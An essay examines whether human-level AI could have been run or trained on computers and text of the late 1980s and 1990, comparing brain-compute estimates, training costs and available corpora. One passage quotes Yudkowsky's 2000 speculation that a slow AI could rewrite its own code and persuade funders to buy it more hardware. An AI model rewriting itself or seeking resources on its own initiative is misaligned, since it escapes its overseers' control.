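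In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, about 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The first group was wrong, but it was a minority. McCarthy was also cautious by 1977. He told a reporter, "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and said the Einsteins should come first.

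We also shouldn't assume that we would have known better. Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of early AI persuasive at the time, but says he can't be confident.

How much weight an insider's word should get depends on how likely insiders would be to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that only one good insight separates the field from AGI. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a leading researcher would say so 80% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, because people who choose this career tend to be hopeful. Hearing the researcher say it should raise your estimate from 10% to only about 13%.

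Insiders are still useful sources, because they usually know what their machines can do and why a particular program fails. But they have judged the distance to general intelligence badly, and not always in the same direction, since many veterans in the late 1990s were talking about it taking centuries. Anyone can check McCarthy's demonstration that a better search examines far fewer chess positions by counting them, but there is no similar check on his claim that the computers of 1977 were fast enough for AI, and his eminence adds little support for it.

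### Tests a claim should pass

Four demands would make most versions of the late-1980s claim much easier to judge.

- Name the missing ingredient. Wolfram called HAL's absence an accident but didn't identify anything that would have made the difference. Hinton did say what neural networks had lacked, and they improved once people supplied it.
- Give its cost in the resources of the time, meaning the machines, money and working hours of 1988. An experiment that now takes an afternoon might have tied up a supercomputer for longer than anyone's career. Good put a price on his forecast in 1962. He was wrong, but at least his readers could see what he was proposing.
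- Say who could have known it, and from what. A formula that follows from a textbook of 1980 is a better candidate than one that researchers noticed only after thousands of experiments.
- Point to something observable today that would look different if the claim were false.

Patent law deals with a similar question of who could have known. Mandel's *A Nonobvious Comparison* explains that an American inventor can't patent something that would already have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. For years the federal appeals court for patents also distinguished between things that were merely obvious to try and things that a skilled person could reasonably expect to work. The Supreme Court loosened this rule in 2007, but the distinction is still useful to historians.

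Much bigger neural networks were obvious to try in 1988, and DARPA's reviewers wanted better machines partly so that people could try them. But hardly anyone had good grounds to expect such networks to lead to general intelligence. Mandel found that similarly placed officials and judges often disagree about what was obvious, so historians shouldn't expect this test to settle every case.

Observations today can't settle everything either, because the running claim is about whether a certain kind of program exists. Demonstrating an AGI on hardware with no more speed or memory than a 1988 supercomputer would prove the running claim. If the same hardware also trained the AGI in a tolerable time, using data that people could have gathered in 1988, that would prove the training claim too. Even then, the program might contain ideas that nobody in 1988 could have had.

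No experiment can prove that AGI could not have been built on a 1988 machine. When a small program fails, that rules out only that program, or at most the method behind it, and someone can always reply that a method needing less computing power has yet to be found. A mathematical proof could rule out all such methods, but nobody has one for general intelligence, and it would need a far more exact definition of AGI than anyone has agreed on. Still, the claim becomes less likely if many capable people look hard for methods that need less computing power and progress stops well above what a 1988 machine could do. If the requirements keep falling, the claim becomes more likely, so the trend is worth watching even before anyone has a complete system.

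## How much computing a human-level intelligence needs to run

Nobody has run an AGI on a machine with as little computing power as a 1988 supercomputer. To judge whether it could be done, people usually estimate how much calculation a brain does and compare that with what computers of the time could do. These estimates are for running a finished system and leave out the computing needed to train it.

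### From one retina to a whole brain

Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand it fairly well and robot vision programs do a similar job. About a million nerve fibres lead from the retina to the brain, and each carries a signal about one small patch of the image, such as whether it contains an edge or something moving. The retina therefore makes about a million detections per image, and it processes about ten images a second. Moravec knew from his own field that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The total is

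1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS (10^14 instructions per second) for the whole brain. This was ten times the figure in his 1988 forecast.

He estimated the brain's memory capacity from its synapses, the connections between nerve cells, where the brain probably stores most of what it learns. He allowed one byte for each of the roughly 100 trillion synapses, for a total of 100 million megabytes.

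A 1990 supercomputer had a speed of about 1,000 MIPS and about 1,000 megabytes of memory. Moravec estimated that human-level intelligence would need 100,000 times as much of both, and that the 1990 machine could just about have done the work of one retina.

The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is scaling by volume. By his numbers, the retina has 100 million nerve cells and the brain has 100 billion, only a thousand times as many. If he had scaled by the number of cells, he would have got 1 million MIPS, and the 1990 machine would have been 1,000 times too slow instead of 100,000. Volume may well be the better guide, since a typical cell in the cortex has far more connections than one in the retina, but nobody knows how much computing those extra connections add.

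Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov, and its special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because that fraction can't be measured independently, and a tenth or a thousandth might have seemed just as plausible.

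In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom got a higher figure by assuming that a computer simulates every nerve cell separately. He multiplied 10^11 cells by 5,000 synapses per cell, 100 signals per second through each synapse, and 5 bits per signal. He rounded the result to 10^17 operations per second, a hundred million times what a 1990 supercomputer could do.

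Bostrom thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower. Large groups of nerve cells often have to fire together to overcome the brain's background noise, so a program might replace a thousand cells with something much simpler. But he warned that people might learn how to do this only after simulating a whole brain without this shortcut. In that case, the first AGI would need more computing than Moravec's lower figure, which would be enough only for later ones.

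The most thorough study is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts. He used four methods. The first adds up the calculation needed to reproduce the brain's signals. The second scales up from a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, as Moravec did. The third uses the brain's energy consumption and the laws of physics to set an upper limit. The fourth is based on how much information nerve cells send each other.

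For the first method, Carlsmith estimated that 10^13 to 10^15 signals pass through synapses each second and that each takes 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce. Multiplying the two low estimates together and the two high estimates together gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software.

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how often nerve cells fire. Bostrom assumed 100 signals a second through each synapse, while Carlsmith assumed 0.1 to 1. With Carlsmith's rates, Bostrom's total would have been 100 to 1,000 times lower.

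### Why the brain doesn't give a minimum

All these figures are for a program that works roughly as the brain does. A different program might need far less computing power, and for some tasks we know one does. Moravec pointed out that people do general-purpose calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction per second. His estimate of the brain's computing power is therefore at least 10^14 times what a machine needs to match people at this work.

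Chess is a less extreme case. Paul Christiano remarked in 2018 that a program can play chess much better than any human while using far less computation than an insect's brain uses. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes found this plausible after a rough check. A chess network with fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers can beat any human, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano thought that human brains are better suited to science than to chess, but that nobody knows how much better.

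Imitating a machine in detail also takes much more computing than doing the same job directly. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) gives an example, added in December 2025. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster. But in the 1990s, people already played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, using programs that copied the console less exactly. Bostrom's method is like the perfect imitation, but an AGI might need only a rough one.

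Some of the brain's machinery may also exist only because nerve cells are slow. Byrnes thinks this is true of the cerebellum, which contains about half of the brain's nerve cells. In his view it makes up for the time that signals take to travel along nerves, and a computer wouldn't have that problem.

Arithmetic and chess show that an estimate based on the brain can be much too high for some tasks, but not that it is too high for general intelligence. Both have simple, exact rules, and evolution never selected our ancestors for either.

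### One gaming PC

Byrnes's estimate is one of the lowest argued for in detail. He gave a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run, at human speed, an AGI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gave an 85% chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run such an AGI at a fifth of human speed or faster. Both figures assume that people have known how to build an AGI for about three years and have spent that time making it efficient.

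The PC's graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 4090, can do about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Byrnes used Carlsmith's first method but thought only 10^13 to 10^14 signals pass through synapses each second. He counted one FLOP per signal, because he suspects much of what a synapse does is as simple as the logical operations "and" and "or". His total is therefore at most 10^14 FLOP/s, about what the card can do. He was also comfortable cutting the figure by perhaps another factor of 100, because a program need not imitate nerve cells at all. He admitted he had no justification for that number.

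His argument about memory is more unusual, because it starts from how much a person knows rather than how many synapses they have. GPT-3 would take up about 100 gigabytes compressed, and he guessed that it holds a hundred times as much knowledge of words, celebrities, insects and so on as any one person. That implies about a gigabyte per person. He thought that about a tenth of the cortex stores this kind of knowledge, so the whole cortex would store about 10 gigabytes. A person would also accumulate this much by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years, which seemed to him, if anything, too much. The graphics card can read 10 gigabytes from its memory a hundred times a second.

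In June 2024 Byrnes corrected this part. A reader had reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text of those books alone would take about 3 gigabytes. Byrnes raised his limit from 10 to 100 gigabytes. He also admitted that he had confused the information a mind uses with the space it needs for learning, since a learner has to keep track of many guesses that turn out to be wrong. He kept both of his probabilities, which seems a little generous, because 100 gigabytes is four times the card's own memory. (It is an upper limit, though, and the true figure could be far lower.)

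Jacob Cannell, who has written his own estimates of what AGI requires, accepted the figure of about 10^14 signals a second but put the computing requirement at about 10^17 FLOP/s. A graphics card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies full tables of numbers. Most nerve cells aren't connected to each other, so a table of the brain's connections would consist mostly of zeros, and most of the card's calculations would be wasted. He also thought that fetching the connection strengths from memory quickly enough would take about 100 cards, and that compressing them would only add more calculation.

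Byrnes replied that if the brain's bulky way of storing knowledge saved calculation, the brain should get more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does. By his rough estimate, GPT-3 gets about ten times more than the brain. Another commenter raised a more serious objection, that using GPT-3 to measure human knowledge assumes a language model already stores everything human-level language requires, when whether it does is the hardest part of the question. This objection seems right, and it makes the memory estimate much less certain than the speed estimate. Forecasters also expected AGI to need much more computing than Byrnes did. The median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, though for a less demanding kind of AGI than his.

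In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes went further, guessing that about one gaming graphics card would be enough even to train an AGI. In an early 2026 conversation, *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he gave no new estimate of the computing needed but still expected AGI to need a different approach from language models. He admitted that he would once have been surprised by how much these models can now do.

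Even by his estimate, the computers of 1990 were too slow. The graphics card is about 83,000 times as fast as a supercomputer of that year, so if the card is only just fast enough, the supercomputer was too slow by nearly as much as Moravec thought. With the extra factor of 100, an AGI would need 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s, and the supercomputer would still be 100 to 1,000 times too slow. Memory would be much less of a problem. The card has only 24 times as much as the supercomputer had, and 10 gigabytes is ten times as much.

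Yudkowsky goes much further. In a conversation that Byrnes quotes, he said that a superintelligence could probably get human-level thinking at human speed out of a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human programmers could do the same on a home computer from 1995, after perhaps a hundred or a thousand years of work. If he is right, the running claim is true by a wide margin. But Byrnes knew of no written argument for Yudkowsky's view, and he doubted that the 16 megabytes of memory a 286 can use at most could hold enough knowledge about the world.

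### Would a slow intelligence count?

The running claim sets no minimum speed for the program. A slower computer with enough memory can run the same program and give the same answers, only later. The table shows how long a 1990 supercomputer would have taken under four of the estimates, assuming it had enough memory. The last row uses the upper end of Byrnes's range, including the extra factor of 100.

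| Estimate | Operations per second needed | Times too slow | One second of thought | An eight-hour working day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 10^17 | 100 million | 3 years | 91,000 years |
| Carlsmith | 10^15 | 1 million | 11.6 days | 910 years |
| Moravec | 10^14 | 100,000 | 28 hours | 91 years |
| Byrnes | 10^12 | 1,000 | 17 minutes | 11 months |

In April 2000, Mike Linksvayer asked on a mailing list why an intelligent program on very slow hardware couldn't simply run slowly. Billy Brown answered that it could in theory, "if you had the storage", but that a human-level AI running a million times slower than a person would be useless.

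Yudkowsky (2000) disagreed in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*. He argued that the AI could rewrite its own code, even if slowly, or leave most of the work to automatic routines and use conscious thought only briefly. It would run much faster on the next year's hardware, and it might persuade IBM or another funder to buy more of the current hardware. Most importantly, its builders would know that they had solved the problem of intelligence.

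The last point is a good one, because funders in the 1980s lacked this kind of proof. The other points are weaker if the machine runs at a millionth of human speed. Between 1990 and 2020, it would have done as much thinking as a person does in about 16 minutes, which is hardly enough to understand its own code, let alone improve it. Its builders would also have had trouble finding out that it worked, because the five-minute conversation in Turing's test would have taken about nine and a half years. A programmer might not have noticed a mistake for decades.

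An AGI running at a thousandth of human speed would have taken 11 months to do a day's work, which is too slow for most practical uses but would still have been a remarkable demonstration. Counting such a slow machine as AGI therefore greatly strengthens the claim that earlier computers could have run one if Byrnes's lowest figures are about right, but barely strengthens it if Carlsmith's estimate is.

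### Memory is harder to replace

Brown was right to add the condition about storage, because a slow processor finishes eventually, but a program that doesn't fit into memory can't run at all unless the computer keeps part of it elsewhere. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls seeing even in the early 1970s that he needed enormously more memory as well as more speed.

Disks could have held the rest. A large disk drive of 1990 held about a gigabyte, so Byrnes's 10 to 100 gigabytes would have taken 10 to 100 drives, which a supercomputer centre could have afforded. Moravec's 100 million megabytes would have taken 100,000 drives. But finding an item on a disk took roughly a hundred thousand times as long as finding it in main memory, so if the program often needed data from the disks, it would have run far more slowly than the table suggests.

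A program can also work some things out again instead of storing them. It doesn't have to remember that 17 × 23 is 391 if it can multiply. But it can't calculate your sister's name or the French word for "spoon", because these don't follow from anything else. It could look such facts up, but it would already have to know enough to understand what it found.

The memory needed to store a vocabulary sets a rough, low minimum for the hardware. The essay *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* considers the Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982 with 64 kilobytes of memory. A list of 10,000 English words takes about 76 kilobytes, so a normal adult vocabulary wouldn't fit without compression, even with no information about what the words mean. Language programs usually represent each word by a hundred numbers or more. At one byte per number, 20,000 words would take at least 2 megabytes.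 That is too much for most home computers of the 1980s, but the argument doesn't rule out the supercomputers of 1990, which could easily store that much.

### How much fits into a small language model

Today's language models provide better evidence about memory, because we can measure both their size and what they do. Engineers measure a model's size in parameters, the numbers it learns in training. When compressed to half a byte each, a billion parameters take up half a gigabyte.

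By early 2023 people were running language models on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a hobbyist's computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. Small models have improved a great deal since then. In 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that its developers say rivals their 72-billion-parameter model from the year before.

In November 2025 another Chinese company, Weibo, released VibeThinker-1.5B, with 1.5 billion parameters. It scored about 74% on the 2025 problems of the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. The original version of DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 70%. But on a set of graduate-level science questions, VibeThinker scored only about 47%, and R1 about 71%. Apparently a small model can reason through a mathematics problem very well, but a large one still does better on questions that depend on knowing many facts. This is roughly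 what one would expect if reasoning needs little memory and knowledge needs a lot.

VibeThinker would take up about three-quarters of a gigabyte when compressed, so it would just fit into the memory of a 1990 supercomputer. A model does about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. VibeThinker would therefore need about 3 billion operations per token, which would take the supercomputer about three seconds at full speed. At that rate, writing 20,000 tokens to solve a hard problem would take about 17 hours.

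Surprisingly, this supports the running claim. A machine that Moravec compared to a single retina could have run a program that beats most people at competition mathematics, if somebody had supplied the code. But the model is not an AGI, because it specialises in problems with answers that a computer can check and can't manage the long and varied projects that people do at work. The abilities those projects require might need much more memory, and an AGI needs all of them at once. VibeThinker's success shows that the brain's figure is far too high for another difficult skill, one closer to general reasoning than chess is.

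### Spare hardware today

If these low estimates are right, today's computers have far more power than an AGI needs. Supercomputers passed Moravec's 10^14 operations per second in 2005, and gaming PCs came close in 2022. On his estimate, the best hardware could have run a finished AGI about twenty years ago. This is a weaker claim than that AGI could have been built decades earlier.

AI researchers call such unused capacity a compute overhang. Nvidia had apparently sold about 130,000 RTX 4090 cards when Byrnes wrote in 2023, mostly to gamers. If one card is enough, a new idea could let each of those PCs run a human-level intelligence almost as soon as the software spread. No such jump was possible in 1990 under any of the estimates in the table. Anyone who had the idea then would have had to wait for better hardware, which would have given everyone else time to anticipate human-level AI.

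Byrnes expects the jump to be very sudden. He thinks the new kind of AI could go from seeming irrelevant to surpassing humans within two years, with 0 to 30 person-years of further research. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman argued in 2023 that building AGI sooner might be safer because less spare hardware would have built up. Byrnes thinks it is already too late for that argument to apply.

A common reply is that the first working version of a technology is usually wasteful. The first AGI would then need a large data centre, and it would reach gaming PCs only after years of improvement, which would give people some warning. Byrnes answers that far more people experiment on small machines than on giant ones, so a startup or a university group could easily find the new method first. That is possible, but the most capable language models appeared first in large data centres, and small models caught up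 later.

People also ask why nobody has found such a powerful idea already. In 2025 Byrnes answered by pointing to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open despite a million-dollar prize. He said a proof might be short and still very hard to find. He conceded that very profitable technologies rarely make a sudden leap that could have come many years earlier, but gave a few examples, including wheels on suitcases. But a wheeled suitcase is easy to build and test once somebody thinks of it, so it is a weak guide to how a new kind of AI would arrive.

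## What could have been trained on the computers and text of the time

VibeThinker would only just have fitted into a 1990 supercomputer, and training it first would have taken far more computation than answering a question. The late-1980s claim is most plausible if we assume that researchers already knew today's methods and lacked only today's computers and text.

The calculation needed to train a language model is fairly easy to estimate. For each token of text, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and backpropagation takes about four more. The total is therefore about

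6 × number of parameters × number of tokens.

GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, is a common test case for what old hardware could have trained. It wrote fluent paragraphs on almost any subject but soon contradicted itself, and it was far from AGI.

### GPT-2 on older supercomputers

OpenAI didn't say how much computation it used to train GPT-2, so Dynomight compared four estimates. The formula gives 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP for a single pass through the text, but OpenAI made several passes. An unsourced claim that training took two days on 256 of Google's TPU chips implies about 8 × 10^20. Another laboratory used about 2.5 × 10^21 to train a model of the same size on 14 times as much text, and one group of researchers gives the same figure for GPT-2. Dynomight settled on 10^21.

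The true figure may be lower. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the company used 32 TPU chips for seven days. That is 224 chip-days instead of 512, or about 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP if each chip worked at the same rate. All the GPT-2 figures below use 10^21 FLOP, so they could be about three times too high.

In 2005 the fastest computer in the world was BlueGene/L, which IBM had built for an American nuclear weapons laboratory for $290 million. By that November it could do 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s. By Dynomight's calculation, a training run of 10^21 FLOP would have taken about 41 days at that speed, but large computers almost never sustain their top speed. At a quarter of it, training would have taken five and a half months.

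Today's methods need much less calculation for the same result. In January 2026 nanochat, Karpathy's open-source program for training small language models, produced a model that slightly outscored GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. Training it took 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP, about a twenty-third of Dynomight's figure for GPT-2. Willison reports that the cost of training fell from about $43,000 to $73, a 600-fold drop. If Dynomight's figure is right, better methods account for a factor of 23 and cheaper computing for the remaining factor of about 26.

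With these methods, BlueGene/L running at a quarter of its top speed could have trained a model as good as GPT-2 in about a week. Japan's Earth Simulator could have done it in two months in 2002, and the largest machines of 1998 would have taken a couple of years. So people who knew today's methods could have had such a model by 2002, seventeen years before OpenAI released GPT-2, provided the methods work as well on those machines as on the chips they were designed for.

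### Today's largest models in 2012

Training the most powerful models takes far more computation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even a fifth of that, 10^26 FLOP, would have taken BlueGene/L 11,000 years.

In 2012, students of Hinton won an image-recognition contest with a network they had trained in about six days on two gaming graphics cards, Nvidia's GTX 580. *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) estimates the largest training run that would have been possible with the same cards in three months on an unlimited budget. The simulator gave 10^26 FLOP, using 16 million cards. At about $300 each, the cards would have cost about $5 billion.

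The simulator divides the work in three ways. It makes 1,024 copies of the model, which train on different text and combine their corrections. It splits each copy's layers into 32 groups, which work one after another as on an assembly line. It also cuts each layer into 512 pieces. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 16.8 million cards.

Without this kind of division, the cards would spend most of their time waiting for each other, so the simulator is mainly used to test how far the division can go. It finds the largest run in which the cards still work at over 80% of the best rate they can sustain. Erdil and Besiroglu had to guess some of the card's properties, such as the delay in sending data, and they assumed ideal conditions.

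The $5 billion doesn't include the computers to put the cards in, the network or the buildings. At roughly 250 watts each, the cards alone would have drawn about 4 gigawatts, while the largest AI data centres of late 2026 are only approaching one gigawatt, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Still, the hardware of 2012 looks surprisingly adequate. One reason nobody used it this way is that nobody then had good grounds to expect such a model to be worth billions.

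MIT FutureTech priced a 10^26 FLOP model on three generations of hardware, setting aside the cost of ideas and data.

| Hardware | Main assumptions | Cost in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1946 | 500 FLOP/s at full speed for nine years | $9 billion trillion |
| Titan, 2012 | 2.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s at 25% of full speed for seven years | $12 billion |
| Rented Nvidia H100 chips, 2026 | 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 40% of full speed, $1.50 an hour | $105 million |

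The first figure is about 70 million times the world's present annual output. It is the cost of buying and powering 700 trillion ENIACs, each of which could perform about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP in its lifetime.

The Titan figure is less reliable than it looks. FutureTech assumed the machines would run at 25% of full speed, based on answers from two AI models. The price is also for 67 Titans that each run for seven years. Training the model within a year would have required about 470 of them, at some $45 billion in 2012 prices. Gaming cards gave almost twenty times as many operations per dollar, partly because they worked with less precise numbers, which neural networks tolerate well.

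### Was it efficiency or spending?

MIT FutureTech uses these costs to argue that hardware efficiency drove progress until 2012 and that spending has driven it since. The comparison contains a small mistake and what looks like a mix-up.

FutureTech's figure for the fall in cost between 1946 and 2012 should be 719 billion-fold, not 719 trillion-fold, because dividing $9 billion trillion by $12 billion gives about 750 billion.

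FutureTech may have mistaken growth in training compute for growth in spending. It assumes that investment in training grew 1.5-fold a year from 1946 to 2012 and 4.3-fold a year after that. Fourteen years of 4.3-fold growth would multiply spending by about 740 million. The two graphics cards of 2012 cost about $600, so a comparable run today would use about $440 billion worth of hardware, but FutureTech prices a 10^26 FLOP run at $105 million. The rates make more sense as growth in compute. Epoch AI tracks compute and spending separately and finds that since 2020, training compute for the leading language models has grown 5-fold a year, while training costs are rising about 3.5-fold a year.

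If the rates do describe compute, spending has to be worked out by dividing compute by the amount of calculation each dollar buys.

| Period | Growth in training compute | Growth in hardware efficiency | Implied growth in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–2012 | 420 billion-fold | 720 billion-fold | about 0.6-fold |
| 2012–2026 | 740 million-fold | 114-fold | 6.5 million-fold |

The corrected numbers fit FutureTech's description of the history even better than the original ones did. Spending on a typical training run hardly changed for 66 years, and almost all the growth came from cheaper calculation. The first row is rough because it compares only two computers, and nobody was training neural networks on ENIAC.

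But a shortage of money would also explain the flat spending. Budgets rose several million-fold once people saw results, and someone who holds this view can ask why they couldn't have risen earlier. In 1946, no budget would have been enough. FutureTech accepts that a government or a very large company could have afforded the computing in 2012. The late-1980s claim falls between those dates, and neither the ENIAC nor the Titan calculation covers it.

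### A thousand supercomputers in 1990

A 1990 supercomputer running at 10^9 FLOP/s could do about 3 × 10^16 FLOP in a year. Training GPT-2 would have taken it about 32,000 years. A thousand of these machines running for ten years would have done about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a third of Dynomight's figure for GPT-2.

The best Connection Machines sustained up to ten times this speed on suitable problems, but even at that speed one machine would have needed 3,200 years. With nanochat's methods, an ordinary supercomputer would have needed 1,400 years, so a thousand such machines running at full speed could have finished in under a year and a half.

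The computers would have been expensive. A Cray Y-MP, the leading American supercomputer of the time, cost roughly $20 million and had a top speed of about 2.7 billion FLOP/s, so a billion FLOP/s cost around $7.5 million. A single Cray could reach about 80% of its top speed on large tables of numbers, which make up most of the work in training. Thousands of Crays working together would have lost time to exchanging results and replacing broken parts, so a quarter of top speed is a more realistic guess. The table shows the cost of finishing each training run in ten years.

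| Training run | FLOP | Billion-FLOP/s machines | Price of the machines in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model like GPT-2, methods of 2026 | 4.3 × 10^19 | 550 | $4 billion |
| GPT-2, methods of 2019 | 10^21 | 13,000 | $95 billion |
| Large present-day model | 10^26 | 1.3 billion | $9,500 trillion |

The Apollo programme cost very roughly $100 billion in 1990 dollars, so the United States could have trained GPT-2 for about the price of the Moon landings. The cost in the last row is about 400 times the world's annual output in 1990.

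Small computers offered more calculation per dollar. By Moravec's price data, training GPT-2 on the best-value machines of 1988 would have cost about $7 billion, or about $300 million with the methods of 2026. The lower figure is less than the $400 million that DARPA's reviewers wanted for neural networks. But the training would have meant getting more than 50,000 small computers to work on one problem, which nobody knew how to do. Small machines also did decimal arithmetic much more slowly than their MIPS ratings suggest, so the real cost would have been higher.

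Memory would also have been a problem. GPT-2's parameters take up 6 gigabytes at four bytes each, and a 1990 supercomputer had about 1 gigabyte of memory. Training takes about four times as much memory as storing the parameters, because the usual method also keeps the latest correction for each parameter and two running averages of earlier corrections. Holding one copy of the model during training would therefore have taken at least 24 of these supercomputers.

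The network would probably have been less of a problem than one might expect, because the processors were so slow. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on batches of about half a million tokens. A thousand supercomputers would have needed about 80 minutes for each batch, and would then have had to share 6 gigabytes of corrections to the model. The fastest links of the time, at about 800 megabits a second, could carry that in a minute. An ordinary office network would have taken another 80 minutes, halving the speed of the project. Splitting the model over 24 machines would have added traffic, though.

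Starting a ten-year training run in 1990 would not have been sensible, because a project that starts later can overtake one already running if hardware and methods keep improving. Epoch AI argues that even today, runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. Desktop computers became about 500 times faster between 1990 and 1998, so a 1998 machine could do in about a week what a 1990 machine did in ten years. To get a model like GPT-2 much before the late 1990s, someone would therefore have had to buy hundreds of supercomputers at once, rather than run fewer machines for longer.

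None of this would have produced an AGI. Nobody knows how much computation training one would take, but Byrnes's guess that a single gaming card would be enough is about as low as serious estimates go. If training took a year, the card would do 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP. A 1990 supercomputer would have needed 83,000 years to do the same, and doing it in ten years would have cost about $250 billion on the table's assumptions. So even if that guess is right, an AGI could not have been trained on any ordinary 1990 budget, unless there is a way of learning that needs hundreds of times less computation still.

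### How much text there was

A reader of Dynomight's essay questioned whether there was enough text to train GPT-2 even in 2005. OpenAI trained it on about 40 gigabytes of text from some 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. In 1990 the web existed only in one laboratory.

The Brown Corpus, a million words from 500 documents published in 1961, was for a long time the standard digital collection of English text. Church and Mercer recall in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Computational Linguistics Using Large Corpora* (1993) that people still considered it large in the early 1980s. It averages about 5.9 characters per word, including spaces. At that rate, the 40 gigabytes of text used to train GPT-2 contain almost 7 billion words, nearly seven thousand times as many as the Brown Corpus.

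But some companies had far more text than the Brown Corpus. In the mid-1980s, IBM's research centre in New York State received a magnetic tape of fourteen years of Canadian parliamentary debates in English and French, which its researchers used to work on machine translation. According to The Walrus, a Canadian magazine, the tape reportedly held over 100 million words, and nobody is sure who sent it or whether they had permission.

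By the early 1990s the same laboratory had collected 583 million words from 18 sources. *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1992) lists the sources in detail.

| Text | Millions of words | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Brown Corpus | 1 | 6 megabytes |
| Canadian Parliament | 85 | 0.5 gigabytes |
| Depositions from a court case involving IBM | 93 | 0.5 gigabytes |
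| United Press International news | 204 | 1.2 gigabytes |
| IBM's whole collection | 583 | 3.4 gigabytes |
| GPT-2's training text | 6,800 | 40 gigabytes |

The rest included the *Washington Post*, two encyclopedias, office mail from IBM and the oil company Amoco, and the Sherlock Holmes stories. So one company had about a twelfth of GPT-2's text before the web became popular. Church and Mercer write that by 1993 many places had hundreds of millions or even billions of words.

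University researchers had far fewer resources, and Church and Mercer think that methods which relied on a lot of data were probably beyond the means of many of them in the 1970s. They noticed that in a collection of classic papers on speech recognition, most authors who used hand-written knowledge worked at universities, while most who used large amounts of data worked in industry. They suggest that some researchers may have chosen hand-written knowledge because they couldn't afford to use large amounts of data.

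Brown and colleagues at IBM used their 583 million words to count how often each word followed the two words before it. They acknowledged that looking at three words at a time "seems almost moronic". They tested the resulting model on the Brown Corpus by measuring how many bits of information it needed, on average, to identify the next character. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so a better model needs fewer bits. IBM's model needed 1.75 bits per character, while nanochat's model of January 2026 needed about 0.75 on its own test text, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the texts differ.

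IBM's researchers could have trained a better model on the same text if they had known how. Their collection had roughly 780 million tokens, enough for a model of 65 million parameters at the ratio used in nanochat's run, about 12 tokens per parameter. Training it would have taken about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, or ten years on one 1990 supercomputer at full speed. Ten machines could have done it in one year at full speed, or four years at a more realistic speed, and IBM could have paid for them. The model would have been far weaker than GPT-2, but it might still have been startling enough to serve as the kind of demonstration Goertzel wanted.

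Storing more text would have been easy. GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text would have filled about 40 large disk drives, costing a few hundred thousand dollars in total, or 200 of the tape cartridges that IBM introduced in 1984. Getting the text into a computer would have cost more, but not a prohibitive amount. A typist working at 60 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year types about 7 million words, so the job would have taken about 950 typists a year and, at $25,000 each, cost about $24 million. Around 70,000 books, a small part of a good university library, would have supplied the text.

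For a model like GPT-2, text was a much smaller obstacle than computing. Text collections were small mainly because nobody had a use for bigger ones. Models on today's scale, however, learn from trillions of words. Ten trillion words would fill 100 million books and take 1.4 million typists one year to type, so collecting that much text was not feasible before the internet.

### Learning from as little text as a child

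Children learn grammar from far fewer words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites research suggesting that they handle grammar much like adults by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. Twice that many words take up 0.6 gigabytes, which would have fitted on a single large disk in 1990. If a program could learn as well as a child from the same number of words, the Canadian tape alone would have held about enough text.

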